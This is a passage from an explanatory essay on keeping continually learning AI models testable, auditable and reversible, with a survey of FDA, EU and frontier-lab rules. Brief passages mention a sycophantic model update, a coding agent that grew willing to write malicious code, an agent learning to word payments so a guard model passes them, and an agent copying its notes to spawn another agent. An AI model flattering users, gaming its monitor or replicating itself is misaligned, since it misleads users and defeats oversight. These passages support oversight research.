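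A fix may also wear off as a copy continues to learn. The forum post suggests a small amount of daily character training, which teaches a model how to behave, before the model goes back to users. This training could correct new faults more robustly than changes to the system prompt. But the post cautions that methods that teach skills well may not correct values as well. Copies on users' own computers might receive neither the fix nor the daily training unless the users install them.

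### What users would lose

A user whose copy has spent months learning a job may not want it restored to an earlier state. The copy may know how the user writes, which suppliers are unreliable and why the team abandoned a plan. After a rollback, the user would have to teach it much of this again. A company that depends on such a copy might tolerate a small fault, and might delay even an important correction until a busy period ends.

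People can also become attached to a model whose weights never change. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and it listed emotional over-reliance among the risks of sycophancy. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and within days it restored the old model for paying customers. A person would probably find it harder to give up a copy that had learned from them for a year.

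Users may resist a rollback most when they enjoy the fault. The people who tried the sycophantic update before its release seemed to like it, so asking each user to approve a rollback would probably leave many flattering copies in place. Companies could reduce the loss by checking and keeping users' notes and files, and letting the restored copy relearn plain facts from them. For a minor fault, the user could reasonably choose between the faulty copy and the restored one. Letting the user choose would be harder to defend if the copy could move other people's money or write code that others run.

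## Can versioning restore what identical copies provided?

Versioning copies that learn separately involves keeping records of each copy's past states, which operators can restore and auditors can examine, and limiting updates so that earlier test results still apply. Good records can restore most of what identical copies offered for rollback and much of what they offered for auditing. Records do little for testing, because a copy with a complete history can still behave in ways that nobody has tested. Keeping test results applicable requires limits on updates, and every limit proposed so far reduces learning or personalisation.

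When a model never stops changing, it is not obvious what counts as a version. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez asks whether a model becomes a new version after a million interactions or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary. An operator can create a boundary by saving a copy's state and computing its hash. Doing this daily for a million copies would create 365 million uniquely identified versions a year, almost all of them untested.

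### Snapshots, deltas and logs

The simplest record is a full snapshot, which contains all of a copy's weights. A model with 500 billion weights of two bytes each takes up one terabyte. Saving a million such copies every day would take a million terabytes, or one exabyte, a day.

If the copies share a fixed base and differ only in their adapters, the operator can save the base once and then save only the adapters. An adapter with 50 million weights takes up 100 megabytes, so saving a million of them daily takes 100 terabytes a day, one ten-thousandth of the storage needed to save every model in full. A year of daily saves for one copy takes 36.5 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. This saving depends on the adapter being small. If learning changes every weight, the record of those changes can be as large as the model.

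An operator can save more space by keeping fewer old states, for example those about 1, 2, 4 and 8 days old, with each age double the last. Ten states per copy reach back 512 days, and a million copies need about one petabyte (1,000 terabytes). But if a fault entered a copy 100 days ago, the operator has to restore the state from 128 days ago and lose 28 days of sound learning.

The operator should keep the base unchanged and store the delta separately, because adding a delta to the weights and later subtracting it may not restore them. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00. Subtracting 0.004 then gives 0.996. If the base is still on file, the operator can stop using the delta instead of subtracting it.

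A third option is to save the released checkpoint and log everything each copy learns from. To recover a copy's state on day 90, software starts from the checkpoint and repeats 90 days of updates in order. The log has to include the text, the copy's own outputs, the users' reactions, the random seeds and the version of the training software. Exchanging 50,000 tokens a day with an assistant produces roughly 200 kilobytes of text, so a million such logs would grow by only 200 gigabytes a day.

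Replay takes computing time, so an operator would probably combine logs with occasional snapshots. Saving every adapter once every 30 days and logging the days between would take about 106 terabytes a month, compared with 3,000 for daily snapshots. No replay would cover more than 30 days. Logs also help auditors more than snapshots do, because they show what a copy learned from as well as what it became.

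All these records conflict with privacy. If a user asks on day 100 for a conversation from day 40 to be deleted, 61 daily snapshots may contain traces of it. The operator would have to destroy those snapshots or rebuild them without the conversation. The conversation is easy to find and delete in a log, but the operator can then no longer replay the copy's actual history.

### Making a replay exact

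A replay on different hardware may round sums differently and produce slightly different weights, and later updates could magnify the difference. An approximate replay may be good enough for an engineer who wants to see roughly how a copy behaved in March. An auditor has a stronger reason to want an exact replay, because if the replayed weights have the same hash as the saved weights, the log is almost certainly complete and accurate. If the weights are only close, the operator may have left something out of the log.

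Researchers have worked on this problem for customers who pay another company to train a model and want to check the work. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for an auditor to repeat the training on a different type of graphics processor. The trainer and the auditor both calculate in a more precise number format than they need and round the results, which removes most small differences. Rounding can fail when a value lies near the midpoint between two permitted results. If the permitted results are whole numbers, one processor may get 2.4999 and round it to 2, while the other gets 2.5001 and rounds it to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

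Copying every rounding decision would create new errors. Suppose the trainer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, while the auditor gets 1.9999. If the auditor copied the decision to round down, it would get 1 instead of 2. The trainer therefore records its decision only when a value is far enough from any value it could be rounded to. With this method, Srivastava and colleagues replicated training exactly across three types of NVIDIA processor, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

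Their scheme also lets an auditor find where two training histories diverge without comparing every checkpoint. The trainer builds a Merkle tree by hashing each checkpoint, then hashing the hashes in pairs until one remains. If the auditor's final hash matches the trainer's, all the checkpoints match. If not, the auditor follows the mismatch down the tree and can find the first differing checkpoint among 1,000 in about ten steps. An operator that published the final hash every day could not later replace a checkpoint unnoticed.

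Exact replay now works on larger models. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced all 2,100 fine-tuning steps it tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Its deterministic arithmetic made each step roughly 9% to 13% slower and hardly affected accuracy. *OPEN-1B* (2026) made every training step of a smaller model reproducible on ordinary processors and on NVIDIA and Apple graphics processors. This could matter for records that have to outlast the hardware, but the central matrix calculations ran several times slower.

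A copy that learns by reinforcement trains on responses it generates. An operator that wants to regenerate those responses exactly, instead of relying on logged outputs, also needs deterministic generation. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, early deterministic software reduced the rate of generation by about 61.5%. A later version cut the slowdown to about 34%, and its developers helped extend the approach to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

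Auditors may not need to replay everything. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick behavioural fingerprints with occasional replay challenges, and tests this on training runs for models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. If an operator has falsified 5% of the steps in a log, an auditor who replays 60 steps at random has a 95% chance of including at least one falsified step. Spot checks are much worse at finding a single conversation that someone removed from a year's records.

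Cryptographic proofs could let an operator show that it trained a model as claimed without handing over the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes records that include the proofs, a commitment to the dataset, and hashes of the starting weights, the final weights and the run's manifest. The commitment fixes the contents of the data without revealing them, which would suit personal assistants. Such proofs have been slow, though. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 inputs to an image model.

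### In-cell learning

In-cell learning goes beyond keeping records, because it limits how far each weight can move from its released value. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gaps between the values that remain after quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits. In a 4-bit file, each weight's value is determined by one of 16 codes and a scale shared across a block of weights. Many nearby values would round to the same code, and the method moves the weight only within that interval, which Liu and colleagues call its cell.

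Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and the released file stores a weight of 0.3. Anything between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. The method leaves a margin of 1% of that range's width at each end, so the weight can move by up to 0.049 in either direction. If training moves it to 0.33, the one-weight model's output for *x* = 3 rises from 0.9 to 0.99, but the weight still rounds to 0.3. The method stores the change of 0.03 in a separate file, which an operator can discard to return to exactly the released model.

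For a whole matrix, the updated weights are

*W* = *Ŵ* + *M* ⊙ tanh(*sBA*).

*Ŵ* contains the released weights, and *M* contains the distance from each weight to the nearer boundary of its cell. *B* and *A* are thin trainable matrices like those in a LoRA adapter, *s* is a fixed number, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, training can't move a weight out of its cell in exact arithmetic. For a model with 27 billion weights, the released file is 12.2 gigabytes and the update is between 0.1 and 0.4 gigabytes.

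These gaps can hold a surprising amount of knowledge. Updated versions of published 4-bit Qwen3 and Gemma models recalled 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. Liu and colleagues had checked that six of the released models did not already know the facts, but did not check the three largest. In a separate test on obscure subjects, the updated models correctly answered 78% to 88% of the questions the released model had got wrong.

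Learning one thing after another was harder. In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion weights learned six sets of 500 facts, rehearsing the earlier sets along with each new one. In both runs, it kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But it learned less from each new set. Recall of a new set fell from 76% for the first to 38% for the sixth in one run, and from 82% to 45% in the other. Without rehearsal, a smaller model kept only 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set after five more updates.

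Each update also uses up some of the room in the cells. An operator can restore it by rounding the current weights to a new 4-bit file, which Liu and colleagues call a major version. In the 8-billion-weight model, this changed about a third of the codes, so a major version is a different model that needs its own tests. Across five such roundings, the average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.80 points, with a standard error of 0.24. When the researchers kept the room constant in a smaller model, they recovered only about a quarter of the lost learning, so lack of room was not the main reason that learning slowed.

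The rounding check also had exceptions. In two runs of the smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update. In the larger model, 37,443 weights left their cells after a single update because their number format was too coarse. Freezing 272,192 weights in the affected blocks fixed this.

### An unchanged file and a changed model

The model's behaviour changed even though the released file stayed recoverable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, the 8-billion-weight model fell from 67.7% to 54.0% over the six sets of facts. Most of that drop, 8.2 points, came with the first set. Scores on three other benchmarks ended 3.0 to 4.7 points lower. A comparison model without the limits, in which 29% of the weights left their cells, lost 14.5 points on HellaSwag. The limited model lost 13.7, so the limits did little to preserve this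 ability.

A model can break completely while every weight stays in its cell. The researchers took an update whose training had already gone badly wrong and moved each weight to the nearest point inside its cell. The resulting model would have passed the rounding check, but it was useless. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was about 2.1 million, compared with roughly 10 to 30 for the released model on ordinary text.

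Liu and colleagues say that auditors should test the weights actually in use, and they do not claim that the release's validation carries over to the updated model. They also note that an update containing misleading facts would pass the same check as one containing true facts. The method offers a fixed point of comparison and a way to return to it exactly.

The evidence is also preliminary, since it comes from a technical report by the method's own developers, and only 16 of its 206 groups of experiments used more than one random seed. The report lists eight claims that the developers withdrew from an earlier draft after further measurements, including the claim that a major version had no measurable downside. All the main experiments taught facts, so nobody knows whether the cells could hold a skill such as negotiating or debugging. The research software also took twice as long to respond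 as the unmodified model.

### Release gates and staged rollout

A release gate requires each update to pass tests before anyone uses it. Cursor does this for updates that go to all its users. The operator can then release an update that passes in stages, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Suppose a fault appears in one session out of 10,000 and each of a million users has one session a day. The fault has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a day at the 1% stage, and should appear about ten times a day at the 10% stage. If users report it, the operator can stop the release before most people receive the update.

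Staged rollout doesn't work for an update that only one copy will receive, because there is no smaller group to try it on. The operator could run the old and new versions side by side for a day and show the user only the old one's answers, but this would double the computation and wouldn't show how the user would have reacted to the new answers.

A gate can appear safe because it rejects every update. In *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026), a simulated robot learned to push objects that varied in how easily they moved. It started with two tasks and later met eight more. A proposed update had to improve performance on the new task without lowering success on protected old tasks by more than five percentage points. The gate tested the old and new versions in the same starting conditions and admitted an update only if the results showed with statistical confidence that it met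 both requirements.

One gate used Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that depends only on the range of possible results. It needed 4,229 pairs of trials per comparison to show that an old skill was intact, even if both versions did the same thing every time. With three comparisons and two versions, the total was 25,374 trials. The largest budget was 20,000, so this gate could never admit any update. Another gate counted how often the two versions had different outcomes. If they never did, it needed only 117 pairs per comparison, or 702 trials in total.

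Both gates had the same 256 opportunities to update. With 2,000 trials for each, the gate that counted disagreements admitted 81 updates (31.6%) and the range-based gate admitted none. With 20,000 trials, the disagreement-counting gate admitted 229 and the range-based gate still admitted none. Neither admitted an update that broke the requirements, so a measure of harmful updates alone would have rated them equally, although the range-based gate had stopped all learning. Ma and Wu therefore propose also reporting missed opportunities, meaning the share of rounds with at least one acceptable update in which the gate adopted none.

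Even the better gate limited the robot's learning. When the gate's decisions affected later learning, it missed 60.4% of opportunities at the smaller budget, and the robot finished with a success rate of 59.6%, compared with 31.4% for a robot that never updated. A robot that accepted every update reached 100% if it rehearsed old tasks and 28.1% if it did not. In this experiment, a good learning method helped more than a good gate. The simulator was very simple, and some of the proposed updates were designed not to affect old skills. Updates to a large model would probably cause more disagreements and need more trials.

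A gate's results also depend on which earlier version it compares each update with. Suppose a copy's success rate on a task rises from 30% at release to 90% and then falls to 26%. A comparison with only the released checkpoint would show a loss of four points and hide most of the decline. Comparing each update only with the previous version could miss a long series of small losses. Ma and Wu's gate keeps an earlier version of the policy as a reference for each task and replaces that reference only when tests confirm that a new version is at least as good.

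Frequent updates give a gate more chances to make a mistake. Ma and Wu divide a fixed allowance for error among all future attempts, with 61% for the first, 15% for the second, and less for each later one. By the hundredth attempt, a comparison that needed 117 identical pairs at first would need 297. This growth is manageable for one model. But even at the starting figure of 702 trials per update, a million copies that updated daily would need 702 million trials a day.

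### Drift budgets

An operator could avoid testing every update by limiting how far a copy may drift before it needs a new test. Barez proposes that regulators require deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with automatic re-evaluation of any model that exceeds it. However, it is hard to choose a distance that predicts behaviour. In-cell learning strictly limits every weight, but its HellaSwag results show that such a limit can guarantee little about how the model behaves.

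Limiting the change in output probabilities would be more useful. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If it equals *K*, the probability of any outcome, such as a harmful answer, can differ by at most

√(*K*/2).

To keep that difference below one percentage point, *K* must be no more than 0.0002. For an answer of 500 tokens, this allows an average of only 0.0000004 per token. In one of the in-cell experiments, two updates trained to affect only their own subjects each still caused a KL divergence of about 0.12 on the other's prompts. A divergence of that size guarantees only that the difference is no more than 24 percentage points, though the true difference may have been much smaller.

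Predicting this divergence from the weights also worked badly. Liu and colleagues estimated it from the size of each cell and the model's sensitivity to each weight taken separately. When they filled the cells with random changes, the actual divergence was 16 to 383 times the estimate. An operator relying on the estimate could unknowingly exceed its budget many times over.

The operator could instead count changed decisions on a fixed set of requests, as described earlier. This saves work only if evaluators accept a looser bound than a full test would give, or use the count to choose which copies to test fully.

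The drift budget should apply only to behaviour that ought to stay the same. A copy that has learned a supplier's new address should give a new answer, and that change should not count as drift. When a copy exceeds its budget, the operator can pause its learning until it passes a full test, or restore an earlier state, as Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest for copies that become hard to predict. If the operator resets a 2% budget after each test, ten successive budgets could allow changes on 20% of requests in total.

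A strict budget for changes in behaviour may leave a model little room to learn. Liu and colleagues compared a gentle and a standard version of their method on a model with 1.7 billion weights. After six sets of facts, the gentle version was within half a point of its starting score on all four benchmarks but recalled only about 11% of the facts on average. The standard version recalled about 34% and lost 1.8 to 6.2 points on the benchmarks. These were single runs, but they suggest how much learning an operator would give up by insisting on unchanged behaviour.

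### Fixed safety components

Barez suggests separating stable components, which hold safety behaviour, from plastic ones, which learn from use. In today's models, however, the weights responsible for refusals are not separate from those that store other knowledge, so an update aimed at one can change the other.

Freezing the original weights and training an adapter is not enough to preserve the model's original behavior. Suppose a model refuses a request when an internal score is above zero, and the original weights give a harmful request a score of 2. If the adapter adds −3, the score becomes −1 and the model answers, even though none of the original weights has changed.

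A stronger separation puts the safety decision in another model with fixed weights. For example, a guard model could check every payment that an accounting agent proposes and block those to unverified bank accounts. Every agent would use the same guard, so one test or audit of the guard would cover all of them, however much the agents differed. The test would still have to include the kinds of payment that agents propose after months of learning. An agent that learns from blocked payments might also learn to describe payments in ways that the guard accepts, so the operator should keep the guard's decisions out of the agent's training data.

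The operator could also limit when an adapter is active. If a fixed program switches it on only for one client's invoices, the copy handles everything else with the tested weights, and the original test results still fully apply to that other work. Ma and Wu make a similar point about their gate, which would not need to test old skills if the system's structure guaranteed that an update could not affect them. But lessons from one client's invoices would not help with another's, even when they are relevant.

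Fixed safety components also limit personalisation. A guard that never learns will keep blocking a security researcher's legitimate work. The operator could give the researcher a different guard, tested for that work, and would still have only a few versions to test instead of a million.

### Bounded and readable updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours updates that are both bounded and readable, and treats both properties as matters of degree. A system can have one without the other. Nobody can read an in-cell update, even though it is bounded. A page of notes can still change behaviour a great deal despite being readable, as happened with the coding agent that became much more willing to write malicious code after reading its own strategies.

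Readable updates are easier to control because software can check what a copy has stored as well as the input it received. If a user spreads a dangerous procedure over 50 harmless-looking messages, a filter that checks them one at a time could miss it. The copy's notes might contain the whole procedure in one place, where a filter could find it.

According to the forum post, updates need not be text to be readable. Some weight changes may turn out to be interpretable, and a memory made of stored activations might correspond closely to a particular document. Text also has a disadvantage, because an agent whose learning is all in a few files could copy them and start another agent like itself without stealing any weights.

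How much would be lost under this approach depends on whether notes are enough, which is still disputed. If they are enough for office work but not for the hardest research, most users would lose little, and operators could reserve close supervision for a small number of research systems.

### Merging copies back together

A company could let copies learn separately for a week and then merge what they learned into one checkpoint. The copies would then be identical again, and one test would cover them all until they next diverged. Liu and colleagues tried merging updates from several "writers", each of which trained the same 1.7-billion-weight model on different facts. Each writer could use only an equal share of the room in every cell, so that the sum of the updates stayed within the cells. They also trained each update to leave the model's responses to unrelated text unchanged.

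| Writers | Average recall before merging | Recall of all facts after merging | Recall for the worst-affected writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.9% | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 93.6% | 50.7% | 2.6% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

The updates interfered even when they changed entirely different weights. In another trial, each of two writers had its own set of matrices. Merging reduced one writer's recall of its own facts from 35% to 23% and the other's from 39% to 15%, because each update had changed how the model answered the other writer's questions.

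Merging in rounds worked better. Every writer trained briefly, the researchers averaged the updates, and all the writers continued from the result, so each could repair what the last merge had damaged. After six rounds, four writers retained 77.7% of their facts, and the worst-affected retained 70.4%. But with eight writers, overall recall was 27.2%, and one writer retained none of its facts. An operator also can't remove one writer's contribution after such rounds, because later training has built on it.

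Results with eight writers suggest that directly merging the weights of a million copies is unlikely to work. A company would more likely train one shared update on the copies' pooled experience, as Cursor does. The copies would still differ, however, if each user kept a personal adapter.

### What each scheme restores

Operators can combine these schemes. A company might give every user a small adapter on a fixed base, save the adapters daily, use one guard model for payments, and compare each copy with the released checkpoint once a week. It could then restore any copy to a recent state, and all copies would share one tested safeguard. But if the weekly comparison used 150 requests per copy, its bound on each copy's failure rate would still be about 20 times looser than the bound a single test gives for identical copies.

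| Scheme | Testing | Auditing | Rollback | Cost in learning or personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full snapshots | No help | Exact past states | To any saved state | None, but storage is very large |
| Fixed base with saved deltas | Base results apply only without the delta | Exact past states and a shared base | To any saved delta, or to the base | Small adapters limit what a copy can learn |
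| Base with a replayable log | No help | Past states and what the copy learned from | Possible, but slower | Exact replay slows training |
| In-cell learning | Released model's results apply only after withdrawing the update | Fixed baseline and a separate update | Exact return to the released file | New learning fell by about half over six sets of facts |
| Release gate with staged rollout | New results for each admitted update | Tested versions to compare | To the last admitted version | Delays, and useful updates rejected |
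| Drift budget | A loose bound, or an alarm for a new test | Shows which copies to examine first | Can trigger a rollback | Learning stops when the budget runs out |
| Fixed safety components | Their results cover every copy | One audit covers the fixed part | No help with the part that learns | Safety rules cannot adapt to each user |
| Bounded, readable updates | Earlier results may remain a better guide | People and software can read what changed | Delete the relevant notes | May not be enough for the hardest work |
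| Periodic merging | One test covers all copies until they diverge | One audit covers the merged checkpoint | To the last merged checkpoint | Loses much of what is particular to each user |

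## How do regulators treat products that learn after approval?

Regulators approve many products by type. A car maker submits a design, the authority tests examples of it, and the maker can then sell any number of cars that match the approved design. Aviation authorities certify aircraft types in much the same way. If an inspector later finds a crack in one aircraft, the authority can order checks for the same problem on every aircraft of that type.

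Type approval suits copies of a frozen model well, because it is easier to verify that two copies have the same weights than that two cars have the same brakes. A copy that changes its own weights no longer matches the approved type after its first update. Cars also change with use, but engineers understand how brakes wear, and inspectors can check them every year. A learning copy can acquire abilities that the approved design never had, and there is no standard inspection for such changes.

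A regulator can decline to approve products that learn in use, or it can approve a range of changes in advance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval, so it provides no way to approve a system that learns in flight. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, takes the second approach.

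### Approving changes in advance

A locked medical algorithm gives the same output for the same input until its maker changes it, while an adaptive one changes as it processes new data. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A maker that wants to change the device significantly generally has to file a new submission, so an adaptive algorithm that updated every night could need one every day.

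In 2019 the FDA proposed a way around this, the predetermined change control plan. A maker submits the plan with the original device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without asking again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. They are optional, as officials stressed in a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes in detail what a plan should contain. The current version, which the FDA (2025) issued in August under the same title, recommends the same three parts:

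- A description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker might retrain the model to improve its accuracy, adapt it to new scanners, or improve it for one group of patients, but must keep the device within its intended use.
- A modification protocol explains where new data will come from, when retraining will begin, how the maker will test the result, and how users will learn of the change.
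- An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The 2024 text asks makers to keep test data separate from training data. It also asks them to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, since either comparison alone can miss a drop in performance. If a new version misses its targets and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker has to record the failure and abandon the change.

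In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker's plan is to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, close to the original level. After retraining, the maker discovers that the software can also predict instability before it begins. The plan doesn't cover this, so the maker must file a new submission before marketing the software for prediction.

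The rule is workable because the software has one job and the maker examines each version before release. A general-purpose assistant that learned by itself could start using a new ability before anyone knew about it. Its developer would also struggle to list in advance the useful things it might learn.

The law also limits how far planned changes can lower the standard for later products. Most AI devices reach the market after their makers show they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. This route accounts for 1,553 of the 1,614 authorisations since 1995 counted in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. If the older device has a change control plan, the maker of the new one must compare it with the older device as it was before any changes under that plan. A modified version can serve as the comparison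 only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

### Different versions at different hospitals

The FDA's guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". The agency is willing to consider plans for such changes, but warns that they are more complex and suggests that makers set boundaries for them. These boundaries are much like the drift budgets proposed for language models. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes an authorised plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

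A plan can also allow copies to diverge. The maker must state whether every device will receive the same update or updates will differ between hospitals or patients, and what local conditions would justify a difference. The plan should also say how often updates are expected, which can range from less than once a year to continuously. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the August 2025 version still includes all of these provisions.

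In another of the FDA's examples, software recommends ventilator settings, and its maker retrains it for patients with a particular disorder. The maker checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and installs the new model only at the hospitals where it applies. The maker doesn't need a new submission if it follows the protocol. But if it has to judge the recommendations by a standard that isn't in the plan, it probably needs a new submission, even though the plan describes the change itself.

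Testing separate versions can require a lot of patients. Suppose a device detects 90% of cases of a disease, and its maker wants to measure that rate to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of patients with the disease that it needs is about

0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96/0.03)² ≈ 384.

One such test is enough if every hospital uses the same version, but if 50 hospitals each have their own, the maker needs 50 tests and a total of 19,200 patients. A hospital that sees 100 of these patients a year would take nearly four years to collect enough for its test, and it couldn't use any of their data to train the device. The maker could test fewer patients by pooling results across hospitals, but only to the extent that the versions behave alike. Occasional local updates for common diseases seem feasible under these rules, but a device that updated itself every night at every hospital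 would change much faster than anyone could test it to this standard.

Pacchiardi and colleagues report that Kerstin Vokinger and co-authors have argued for monitoring medical devices after approval and running standardised tests on them as they learn. A hospital could, for example, run the same labelled scans through a device every week, as long as the device never trained on them. Pacchiardi and colleagues think testing every step this way is infeasible for general-purpose systems, but they recommend borrowing another practice from medicine, where regulators collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale.

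Reports of side effects are useful partly because all the patients took the same drug. If 20 hospitals with 20 versions of a device each report one strange reading, the cause may be one fault that all the versions inherited or 20 unrelated faults. The FDA anticipates some of this difficulty in its guidance. It asks makers how they will track harm from different updates and whether they have a plan to roll an update back, and it says that labelling should reflect changes made at particular sites.

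### Few plans and no clear case of continuous learning

Few makers have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

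*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher figure for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had plans. The two studies probably selected devices differently, since the other study's larger sample averages about 265 devices a year. In both studies, a large majority of devices had no plan.

A device with an authorised plan can still be locked, meaning that it doesn't learn by itself. One example is Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. It was also tested on patients whose data had not been used to train it. This resembles how a language model company releases a new checkpoint.

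The FDA has said how it would consider continuous learning, but no authorised medical device is publicly known to change its own model in use without its maker's involvement, so there is little experience to show how strict the agency would be. The FDA also plans to finalise guidance on change control plans for all medical devices, and *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists this among the agency's priorities for 2026.

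### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, a category that includes software for choosing job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

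Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn "shall not constitute a substantial modification" if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This exception does not distinguish between an update for all copies and one for a single customer, so in principle it could cover copies that diverge.

How much the exception permits depends on how precisely a provider must describe the changes, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify this. The provider of a hiring tool might promise to keep its error rate below 5% for every group of applicants, which an inspector could check. Or it might say only that the tool will improve with experience, which would allow almost any change. The same article describes the FDA's plans as the most developed model for European regulators to follow.

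The definition also leaves some doubt about small changes that the provider did not plan. A series of these changes could take a system out of compliance even if most would not do so alone. Regulators could avoid this problem by judging the total change since the last assessment.

For systems that learn from the results of their own decisions, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". For example, if a hiring tool favours graduates of one university, the employer will mostly see how those graduates perform. A tool that trains on these records may then favour them more strongly.

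A copy of an assistant can enter a similar loop when a user's approval makes it more agreeable, which wins more approval. It is unclear whether a court would count that as bias. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

### What triggers a new assessment of a frontier model

General-purpose models come under separate EU rules. A company that signs the voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 agrees to report why it considers its model's most serious risks acceptable. It must update the report if the model's capabilities or tendencies change materially, for example through further training. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must generally update the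 report at least every six months.

It is unclear whether continual learning counts as a deliberate change, because a company chooses the update rule but nobody chooses what a particular copy learns. The six-monthly update would probably catch gradual drift in one model that everyone shares. But if a million copies had diverged, the company would have to decide which of them the report should describe.

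California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A large developer could therefore adopt a test that small updates never meet, although it would have to publish that test.

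Companies' own frameworks have treated small updates differently. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since been replaced, required a new comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The company counted from the last model that had received such an assessment, so small updates added up. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers incremental updates that produce an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Many modest updates could escape that trigger if the company compared each one only with the update before.

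Both triggers concern increases in capability. A model can start refusing fewer harmful requests, or become sycophantic like the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, without becoming more capable. Companies would need separate triggers for changes in what a model tends to do.

Some rules use the amount of computing in training as a sign of a model's capability. In an October 2026 opinion article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan argues that continual learning will make such thresholds much less useful, because a small model could become far more capable after release and still stay below them. A rough calculation supports him on the computing. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a copy with 500 billion weights that learns from 50,000 tokens a day uses

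6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁴) = 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a day.

Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 10²⁵ operations, this copy would take about 60,000 years to reach that threshold. A million such copies would together reach it in 22 days, but if each belonged to a different customer, no customer would come close to it.

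In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests that evaluators state how long their results remain valid. A regulator could let a test result expire after 90 days or 100 updates, whichever came first, so nobody would have to decide whether a particular update was substantial. He also proposes continuous certification, in which regulators could see a model's behaviour in real time. Applying either idea to separate copies would bring the testing costs and privacy problems described earlier.

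### Who is liable for what a copy learns

If a copy learns something after release and causes harm, a court may have to decide whether its developer or the organisation using it should pay. Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, proposes an answer based on electricity supply. When electricity first reached homes, bad wiring caused shocks and house fires. The law came to hold the power company responsible up to the meter and the household responsible beyond it.

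Matthan would require developers to build safety guardrails that survive continual learning. A developer that did so would not be liable for harm resulting from what users trained the model to do. The deployer would be strictly liable, meaning it would have to pay for the harm however careful it had been. His example is a law firm whose model learns from every opinion and correction its lawyers write. The model might become exceptionally good at finding loopholes, which criminals could exploit.

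There is a good case for making deployers responsible. The law firm chooses what its model learns from and what work the model does, and the firm benefits from the result. Strict liability would give the firm a reason to supervise the model closely, and victims would not have to prove which precaution the firm had neglected.

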